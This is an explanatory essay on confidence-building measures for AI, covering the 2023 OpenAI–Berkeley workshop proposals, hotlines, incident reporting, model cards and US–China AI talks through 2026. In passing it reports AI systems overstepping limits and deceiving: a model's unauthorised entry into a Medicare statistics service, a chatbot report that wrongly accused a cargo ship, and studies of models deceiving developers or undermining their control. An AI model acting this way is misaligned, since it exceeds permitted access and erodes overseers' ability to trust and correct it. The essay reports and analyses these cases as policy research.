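# Confidence-building measures for AI: the proposals of the 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop

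## What did the 2023 workshop propose, and what did it build on?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step, usually voluntary, that states take to make their conduct more predictable to each other and so lower the risk of a conflict none of them wants. The idea comes from the Cold War. In August 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, published the proceedings of a workshop that applied the idea to foundation models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. The resulting paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and 21 colleagues, lists measures ranging from crisis hotlines between governments to hidden marks in AI-generated images.

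### Why rivals misread each other

A government responding to a rival's move must guess the rival's capabilities and intentions, and secrecy makes both hard to guess well. Shoker and colleagues give misperception a prominent causal role in both World Wars, the Korean and Vietnam wars, and the Syrian civil war. That list is sweeping, but the case for confidence-building measures requires only that actions sometimes worsen a crisis when nobody meant them to, which specialists call inadvertent escalation. The history of false nuclear alarms shows that this danger is real.

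After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union began to treat the danger of war as a shared problem. They agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1963 and on rules for encounters between their navies, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in 1972, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre recount in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the think tank CNAS. The idea of confidence-building measures (CBMs) entered diplomatic language at the Helsinki conference of 1975. Under the first European CBMs, 35 states exchanged information about military activities, announced them and admitted observers, according to Ioana Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

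Horowitz and Scharre separate such steps from arms control, in which states agree to give up certain weapons or certain uses of them. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, notes that no definition of a CBM is universally accepted. Unlike Horowitz and Scharre, she counts arms control as a CBM. She classes it as "capability-based", along with data exchanges, and classes hotlines and regular talks as "behaviour-based".

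AI makes it harder to judge a rival's capabilities and intentions. Observers can count missiles, but they can't see the software inside a weapon. If an autonomous drone opens fire, the other side may not know whether a commander intended it. Romansky adds that private companies lead the field and sell the same technology to civilian and military customers, so outsiders struggle to tell how advanced a state is or why it bought a system. Horowitz and Scharre allow that AI could also have the opposite effect, since its use in intelligence work might reveal military strength clearly enough to prevent some conflicts.

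### Proposals before 2023

Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, contributed to several of the early proposals. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney argued for starting talks early, because no state can be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of war until armies have fought with it. They thought dialogue modeled on that of the Cold War could help states learn this faster. But they also examined the conditions that had produced the first CBMs and concluded that such measures would probably fail today unless states adapted them.

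In January 2021 Horowitz and Scharre developed this general case into a list of specific measures. The list includes a code of conduct, published procedures for testing military AI, visible markings to show how autonomous a vehicle is, areas closed to autonomous vehicles, a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and an incidents agreement for autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 agreement. They also describe the possible drawbacks of each measure. For example, a country that shares its testing methods may make a rival's weapons less prone to accidents and therefore more effective in war. They leave open whether a reliable enemy system is worse than an unreliable one.

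The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, published its final report in the same year, and Shoker and colleagues cite it as an explicit call for CBMs. They took their terms for three kinds of risk from a 2021 article by Horowitz and Kahn in *The Washington Quarterly*. In an accident, an AI system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, leaders or operators intensify a situation by using a system inappropriately. In unintentional conflict, uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave makes it harder for a state to signal to its adversary, which makes war more likely regardless of what either side wants.

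Puscas then brought the subject into the UN system. Her 2022 paper opened a two-phase UNIDIR project to map the risks of military AI and then look for measures against them. The mapping matters because similar failures can have very different consequences. A mistake in mission planning may not alarm anyone abroad, but a drone that strays over a neighbour's border during a tense week might. UNIDIR limited the project to military uses because civilian AI safety already had more researchers. For the later study, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective*, it consulted national representatives through a workshop and surveys.

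The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, had already published a report on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Shoker and colleagues cite it when discussing the hope that even adversaries might develop basic safety tests together, because both sides usually want systems to be safe. Three of the four people who wrote it, Alexa Wehsener, Reddie and Leah Walker, later co-wrote the 2023 proceedings.

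### From weapons to foundation models

Much of the 2021 catalogue concerns things that armed forces own, such as drones, ships and launch systems. By contrast, the same foundation model can summarise intelligence reports for a general and essays for a student. The main UN talks on autonomous weapons cover what the forum identifies as a weapon. Shoker and colleagues point out that this leaves out generative AI, which can influence a conflict without being a weapon.

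Foundation models also differ in ownership. Private companies develop most of them, and a foreign ministry can hardly promise to publish the test results of a model it does not control. The workshop therefore addressed its measures to AI laboratories as well as governments. Reddie, Shoker and Walker (2023), in a summary also titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, name Horowitz and Scharre's report as a forerunner and describe two advances on earlier work. They wanted to cover the risks of AI in widespread civilian use as well as in the military, and to offer measures suited to foundation models rather than general areas for cooperation.

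OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which Shoker led, and Reddie's Berkeley lab hosted the workshop. People from AI labs, government, universities and civil society heard presentations, then split into groups to design measures. They focused on human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation through misperception. The proceedings don't give the workshop's date or the number of attendees.

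Ten of the 23 authors worked at companies: five at OpenAI, two each at Anthropic and Hugging Face, and one at Microsoft. Seven were at Berkeley. The other six belonged to CNAS, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Institute for Security and Technology. No author lists an affiliation with a government or with a Chinese or Russian institution. Some participants chose to stay anonymous, and they may have come from a wider range of institutions. According to a disclaimer, the claims do not represent the views of any author's organisation, so taking part did not commit any company or government to anything.

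The workshop proceedings exclude cyber risks on the grounds that existing legal work and UN talks on conduct in cyberspace already address them. This boundary is hard to maintain because two of the institutions the proceedings use as models, national computer emergency response teams and NATO's Locked Shields exercise, come from cybersecurity.

### The measures

The abstract lists six measures and the introduction lists seven, because the abstract combines red teaming and table-top exercises into a single item. The table follows the longer list and draws on the proceedings and on the summary by Reddie and colleagues.

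| Measure | What the parties would do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Keep a standing communication link between governments | Clarify who or what caused an escalation, and which lines the other side must not cross |
| Incident sharing | Report accidents, near misses and misuse to each other | Help others recognise the same failure and respond sooner |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Publish what a model or product is for, where it fails and how testers probed it | Help outsiders interpret a system's behaviour without access to the model |
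| Content provenance and watermarks | Attach a record of origin to media, or hide a signal in AI output | Make AI-generated material traceable, so that it misleads fewer people in a crisis |
| Collaborative red teaming | Probe models together for dangerous abilities and failures | Acquaint the participants with the risks and improve their readiness for emergencies |
| Table-top exercises | Act out their responses to an imagined crisis | Learn each other's procedures and sensitivities before a real crisis |
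| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Exchange the examples and tests that developers use to make models refuse dangerous requests | Raise the standard of safety across labs, especially small ones |

The body of the proceedings includes another idea, found on neither list, that states could publish their procedures for testing, buying and approving AI systems. If even that reveals too much, they could name only the people who must approve the development or use of the most worrying capabilities. Shoker and colleagues do not present the measures as a finished programme, and they say that some are less feasible than others in the present international climate.

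### Is it a strength that nobody has to comply?

None of the seven measures needs a treaty, which the workshop paper presents as an advantage. Negotiations among fewer parties take less time and money. A government reluctant to stake its full credibility on a treaty may still accept a voluntary measure. The parties can rewrite the terms as the technology changes, which matters because developers often discover what a model can do only when they test it after training. States that distrust each other can start with a small measure and build formal rules on it later. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) adds that treaties have become hard to conclude and even to keep, while in the United States a non-binding arrangement needs no approval from Congress.

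Confidence-building measures for foundation models probably can't be limited to a few parties. Two navies could settle the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between them, but according to the workshop, many measures for foundation models must also include companies and other private bodies, each with its own secrets and customers.

A more serious objection is that a state can drop a voluntary measure as easily as it adopted it. Shoker and colleagues partly concede this when they say that CBMs are easier to modify and add, in a parenthesis, that they are also easier to discard. Puscas lists the usual failures: states carry out only the parts they like, deceive their partners, or change course when their domestic politics change. In their 2024 essay, the workshop's organisers count it as an advantage that a state can revoke a CBM to protest a competitor's behaviour. But states are most likely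 to protest in this way during a crisis, when the measure would have been most useful.

The historical record supports both sides. Shoker and colleagues report that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine, under a Cold War arrangement. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, but the two armies mostly avoided using firearms, as they had agreed in 1996 and 2005. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably held down the number of deaths. The United States and China signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. Horowitz and Scharre think this is because CBMs depend on shared interests. The major powers do not clearly have shared interests in cyberspace, where efforts to agree on rules have achieved little.

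A treaty would not necessarily hold better than a voluntary measure, since states have also walked out of nuclear arms control treaties. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that bans on particular military uses of AI are possible if states define clearly what is banned and can check that others comply. The second condition is hard to meet for software. Where nobody can meet it, the choice is between a voluntary measure and nothing, so the objection that states can leave voluntary measures is much weaker. The freedom to leave can even be useful, because a state that keeps sharing information when it could stop gives its rival some reassurance.

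It would still be rash to assume that what worked in the Cold War will work for AI. States have some chance of seeing each other's physical activities, such as missile launches and troop movements, for themselves. They have no such way to check a statement about what a model did in a laboratory test, and a state may lose little by making a false one.

### The obstacles that the authors admit

Shoker and colleagues end with three problems that could keep states from adopting these measures. The first is that policymakers know less about AI than technologists do, and diplomacy moves more slowly than the technology. Officials who do not know what models exist in their own country cannot give foreign counterparts much assurance about them. The participants wanted more frank conversations between policymakers and technologists, and noted that such meetings had so far been sporadic and organised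 by volunteers.

The measures also have no one responsible for running them. A shared record of incidents, for example, needs money, a trusted third party, and enough staff to receive reports and check their quality. Suggestions for who could do this work ranged from new offices inside existing agencies, such as the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, to a new international institution. Two of the groups independently used the International Atomic Energy Agency as a comparison, which the workshop proceedings call overused and possibly misleading. Reddie and colleagues acknowledged a month later that all the measures still lacked a path to implementation, including timetables, a division of work between public and private bodies, and people with clear authority to maintain them.

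The last difficulty is that states may lack a motive to take part. A state that is behind in AI may suspect that openness will make its disadvantage permanent, and states in general hesitate to limit themselves without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. France's Defence Ethics Committee, for instance, advised in 2021 that research on autonomy in weapons should continue, partly to counter enemy development of such weapons. The organisers' 2024 essay adds that states will join only if they interpret the risks in the same way, and Shoker and colleagues warn against assuming that they will. The workshop's participants proposed rewarding states that accepted monitoring, first with access to shared facilities for testing AI, and later with access to data and subsidies for young companies. The United States and China, whose participation matters most, already have plenty of data,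 and the authors doubt that the offer would persuade them.

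## Can a hotline and shared incident reports stop an AI accident becoming a crisis?

A hotline can shorten the time a rival government spends guessing what an AI malfunction meant, though it cannot prevent the malfunction. The caller can say whether a commander, a junior operator or an AI system acting without instructions caused an event. In quieter times, governments can also use the hotline to state their "red lines". Incident sharing works more slowly, by letting others learn from a failure before they have a similar one.

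### Iran Air 655 and a Chinese cargo ship

The workshop's main example is from July 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, helps identify them and guides missiles. In Shoker and colleagues' account, Aegis first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew kept relying on the first identification. The commander of a nearby ship, the USS Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian but said nothing because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement.

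The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded instead from the recorded data that Aegis had worked properly. It had tracked the aircraft climbing and picked up its civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, and one linked it to a military code that probably came from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. Fogarty's team pointed to stress and expectation, since the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian boats and its crew thought an Iranian fighter might appear.

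So Iran Air 655 is a weak example of people trusting a faulty machine, and a better one of how hard it is to establish who or what went wrong. The workshop paper cites the Navy's investigation in a footnote but gives a different account of who or what was at fault.

A hotline could not have saved the airliner, which was in the air for about seven minutes. The US government could have used one afterwards to explain the attack to Iran's leaders, but it expressed regret in public the same day, and they didn't believe its explanation and still called the attack deliberate.

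A more recent near miss involved a chatbot. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, relays a CNN report about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the American war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to assess the ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already flying and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that its claim was unsound. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment, so the details remain uncertain.

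If the story is right, a careful reader prevented the crisis without anyone needing to call Beijing. A hotline would have mattered if the troops had boarded. Washington would then have had to admit that its forces had acted on information a chatbot had made up, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe such an embarrassing explanation.

### Answered and unanswered calls

The Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, was a teleprinter link. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American carrier aircraft heading for the scene were there to investigate. Soviet forces could detect the aircraft but could not see their orders. An AI hotline would have a similar purpose, but the sender may not yet understand what its own system has done.

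The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with smaller events. The American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. They also agreed to exchange information about collisions and similar incidents through their naval attachés, and to meet every year to review the agreement. This let officers settle complaints without involving their leaders. For AI, such a routine might be more useful than a hotline between presidents, because most malfunctions will be too minor or too ambiguous for a president to call about.

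Neither model helps if the other side refuses to talk. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese military would not take the call. China's defence ministry said afterwards that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

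Shoker and colleagues also collect other reasons offered by researchers outside the government. Some thought that the Chinese military sees transparency as a disadvantage, because it makes bold American behaviour near China seem normal. Another said that nobody in the Chinese system wants to be the officer who made a mistake or who carries bad news upwards. The balloon episode fits both explanations, but they have different implications for an AI channel. A rule that obliges a duty officer to answer and pass on the message could solve much of the problem if officers fear blame, but no staffing rule will help if silence is a deliberate policy.

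Shoker and colleagues add that with three major military powers, one might gain by exploiting crisis communication between the other two, a complication the Cold War model lacks.

### Who receives an incident report?

In the passage that Shoker and colleagues quote, Horowitz and Scharre propose an incidents agreement partly to reduce doubt about how far a human intended an autonomous vehicle's actions. Workshop participants wanted something broader, because accidents with new technology often begin far from any border. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker off Singapore, and ten sailors died. Confusion over the ship's new touchscreen controls contributed to the collision. Another navy that knew the details could check its own controls for the same flaw.

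In 2023, existing public collections of AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, relied mainly on journalists. One entry concerns a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which reportedly caused a brief fall in share prices. Journalists notice public events like this but miss most of what goes wrong inside a laboratory or a military headquarters. The participants therefore suggested a separate database for incidents that affect international security, with a possible focus on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected model behaviour. They thought a body similar to a computer emergency response team could run it. Such teams collect reports of cyberattacks, warn others who may be at risk and help victims recover.

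The workshop participants did not settle what should count as an incident, though they saw a possible distinction between a dangerous new ability, such as helping to design a biological or chemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. They also did not settle why anyone would report a failure that might embarrass them or help a competitor. They could point to methods other industries use to protect secrets, including anonymous data, confidentiality agreements, security audits and trusted third parties. But those industries usually have a regulator that can punish companies for failing to report, and no regulator has that power over rival states.

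Lawmakers have since defined AI incidents in domestic law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common format for incident reports. The same year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share safety information with one another.

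| Scheme | What to report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Injury or death from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority able to respond |
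| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| OECD format | Events in which AI leads to harm of these kinds, and hazards that plausibly could | None | Any body that adopts the format |
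| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | None made public | Other member companies |

None of these schemes sends reports to a rival government. California's agency may forward the reports it receives to the US federal government, but an official there would still have to decide to tell China. A Chinese company that offers a sufficiently capable model in Europe would have to report incidents to the AI Office, so the EU could learn of a failure at that company through ordinary regulation. But the EU law does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones most likely to alarm another state.

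Reporting thresholds are a further problem because regulators mostly base them on how much harm an event did. A rival government wants to know whether the event was an attack, and even a harmless event can look very much like one.

### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, calls the results modest. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had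 once been, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no procedure for ensuring this. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel lapsed when the American administration changed, and so did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it.

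China announced a new AI dialogue after President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) reports that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". CNN had published its story about the cargo ship two days earlier, but Huxiu notes that neither government has linked the two.

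Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by" November 2026 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. The American text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said China had agreed to this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does the announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

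A larger gap concerns the armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. The ministry listed this separately from the AI channel, which has been a Treasury project on the American side. A mistaken boarding of a cargo ship would concern both channels, so officials would need to know in advance which one to use.

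The agreement closely resembles two of the workshop's proposals, though neither government's text credits the workshop, and the Cold War hotline is a more obvious precedent. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, explicitly treats the agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, but notes that it has no means of enforcement or verification and leaves the balance of AI power unchanged. These limits help explain why two governments in open competition could agree to it within a week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The balloon episode supports their argument, because officials get no practice in answering a line that is used only in emergencies.

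Chinese commentators have been more specific about what is missing. In October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda for the US–China AI dialogue in November. The two sides would first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Consequences for failing to report would go beyond a voluntary measure, and American officials have not publicly proposed anything like them. Huxiu describes an unresolved dispute over who decides that an incident threatens national security, with China resisting any threshold that one side could set alone. The piece is a reposted commentary with some inconsistent dates, so it is weak evidence of where the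 negotiations stand.

Academics in China share this worry. A scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake a malfunction in another's system for a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and favours narrow steps, such as joint or parallel scenario exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, makes the same point about cyber incidents.

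Public accounts do not show whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November while American limits on chip sales were still in dispute, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

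The next day Bessent said instead that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first standard is stricter, since it would cover even a drone choosing its route, while the second might allow a drone to open fire on its own in a skirmish. In the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he mentioned neither a session of the dialogue nor the opening of the incident channel. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the dialogue as due that month. Four days later, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how even the military pledge would work.

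The two governments have agreed to have a channel, but there is no public evidence that anyone is staffing it at either end. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### If the Medicare intrusion had happened in China

In June 2026, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia is an American ally, and an apology and a technical explanation can do much to resolve such an incident between allies. They might have done less if the service had belonged to the Chinese government.

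Either the Chinese operators or the American company might notice the intrusion first. The operators could find strange activity in their server records and trace it to the company. They would see what the intruder did, but not whether a person had told it to. The company could find the intrusion in its records of the model's actions, and only the company would have direct evidence of the model's instructions. The American government might know nothing, because an intrusion that injured nobody would probably fall outside SB 53 unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that pointed to a catastrophic risk. The American government could then first learn of the intrusion from an accusation by the Chinese government.

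It is also unclear who would place the call. The company could write to the operators of the service, as security researchers do when they find a flaw, but it has no authority to speak for the United States. Its lawyers might want to investigate before admitting anything. If it did inform Washington, an official would have to judge whether the event was serious enough for the new channel, and the two governments have published no threshold for that. Each step would take time, and Chinese investigators would meanwhile be forming their own theory.

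The United States could tell China that a model did this, that nobody ordered it, and that it has stopped. An intelligence agency caught spying could send the same message. China could compare the American account with its own server records, and a match on times, files and actions would show that the account was accurate about what had happened, but much less about intent. The company could hand over the model's instructions and a record of each step it took, but these would come from the accused side, could be incomplete, and might reveal commercial secrets. An AI channel could make matters worse if states learned to use "the model did it" as a standard excuse.

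An early warning is more believable than the same statement made in reply to an accusation, because a government running a secret operation has little reason to reveal it before the victim notices. This is the best argument for a low reporting threshold and for rehearsing such calls in table-top exercises. The usefulness of the government channel therefore also depends on how soon companies tell their own governments about events that have hurt nobody.

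## What can model cards and watermarks show a rival government?

A model card describes the ways a system is known to fail, so a rival government could learn about a possible malfunction long before it happens. Content provenance can show that a video of a general came from the general's own ministry.

### What a system card contains

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a model card with each machine-learning model, describing its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI compared dangerous answers that an early version had given testers with the released version's refusals. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and computing power from the accompanying technical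 report.

Shoker and colleagues think model cards are suitable for sharing with rivals because they disclose information selectively. A reader can learn what a system does and where it fails without access to the model or the research details needed to copy it. This assumes, as the workshop did more broadly, that safety and performance are separate lines of research, so states can cooperate on safety while keeping performance advances to themselves.

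Shoker and colleagues want a military model card to also cover the risks that arise when people and machines work together, such as over-reliance, which was the danger in the cargo-ship story.

The workshop paper gives the example of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In 2021 a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council wrote that forces in Libya had used weapons of this kind to hunt down retreating fighters, and that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. Some newspapers reported this as possibly the first attack by an autonomous weapon. But the panel did not say whether the drones had chosen their own targets, and the manufacturer insisted that an operator must select them. An accurate model card would have shown whether the Kargu-2 had an autonomous attack mode. To learn whether anyone had switched that mode on in Libya, investigators would have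 needed records from the drone or its operators.

### Why outsiders can't check a card

Shoker and colleagues concede that outsiders struggle to verify what a model card contains. Developers often document a base model, the raw product of training, but give the public a version refined to be safer, so nobody outside can repeat the tests. A rival may also mislead on purpose, exaggerating a model's abilities to deter an attack or understating them so that competitors don't hurry to catch up. Workshop participants therefore wanted joint red teaming to back up the cards.

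A model card can mislead a rival government even when the developer has filled it in honestly. In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI points out that a modern model's results depend on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work. A model that fails a test in a simple harness may pass in a better one, so a foreign analyst who sees only the score could badly underestimate the model.

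Shoker and colleagues mistakenly list the Biological Weapons Convention among the treaties with mechanisms for third-party checks. The convention has no inspectors, and talks on creating an inspection system collapsed in 2001. Its members instead send one another yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, a confidence-building measure they agreed on in 1986. The Soviet Union took part while running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. System cards are more like those declarations than like a nuclear inspection.

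Shoker and colleagues note that efforts to detect AI misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. They doubt that monitoring hardware will be enough, given better algorithms and freely available models. Counting a country's chips also reveals little about how they are used.

Some participants also worried that even accurate information can be dangerous. Navies hide nuclear missiles in submarines so that they can retaliate after an attack. An accurate model card for a system that finds submarines could lead a rival to believe that its missiles were no longer safe.

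### Publishing who has to approve a weapon

Shoker and colleagues suggest publishing approval procedures instead, and cite an American example, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires most new weapons that select and attack targets without further human action to pass two senior reviews. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development starts. The same officials must approve it again before it enters service, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The directive exempts some systems, including certain supervised defences for ships and bases, and the deputy secretary can waive a review when the military need is urgent.

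A foreign ministry can learn from the directive which offices would have to agree before the United States built an autonomous weapon. But the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to announce which weapons it has reviewed or exempted from review, so other governments can't tell how faithfully officials follow it. Shoker and colleagues say only that the directive makes some progress and does not satisfy every advocate. Its one advantage over a model card is that publishing it reveals almost no secrets.

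### What developers publish in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, from the data and computing power behind a model to the effects of its use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of about 41 for 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. The average fell partly because the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had once disclosed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

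IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group with the Chinese companies DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26). American companies scored higher on average, although xAI and Midjourney are also American. The difference came mostly from information about what happens after a model's release.

Much of what the index measures, such as the instructions given to people who label data, matters little to a defence ministry, but the findings about testing matter more. Wan and colleagues found that developers publish many test results, but often with too little detail to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model's score overstates its ability if it was trained on the questions.

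DeepSeek and Alibaba publish thin documents, but they release the weights of many of their models, the numbers that training produces, so a foreign government can download a model and test it without asking anyone. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Such tests are better evidence than any card, but they have gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe. A government also can't learn anything from public weights about a version that an army has adapted for itself.

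Shoker and colleagues also complained that developers put model cards on websites for programmers, in language that policymakers could not follow. Free Systems' *Model Cards* now presents the cards for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models as trading cards, so that readers can compare the safety evidence and spot gaps.

Legislators have begun to require disclosure, but much of it goes to regulators. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment. Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets or American national security, which cover most of what a rival would want to know. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data and to give the AI Office fuller technical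 documentation on request. China requires many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure.

Like model cards, international questionnaires contain claims that a foreign reader cannot verify. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, for example, one company answered "yes" when asked whether it used incident reports to help identify risks.

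### Do evaluators inside the companies solve the problem?

An outside evaluator could in principle vouch for a developer's statements without revealing the secrets behind them. Anthropic gave roughly this reason on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers those redactions justified.

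OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

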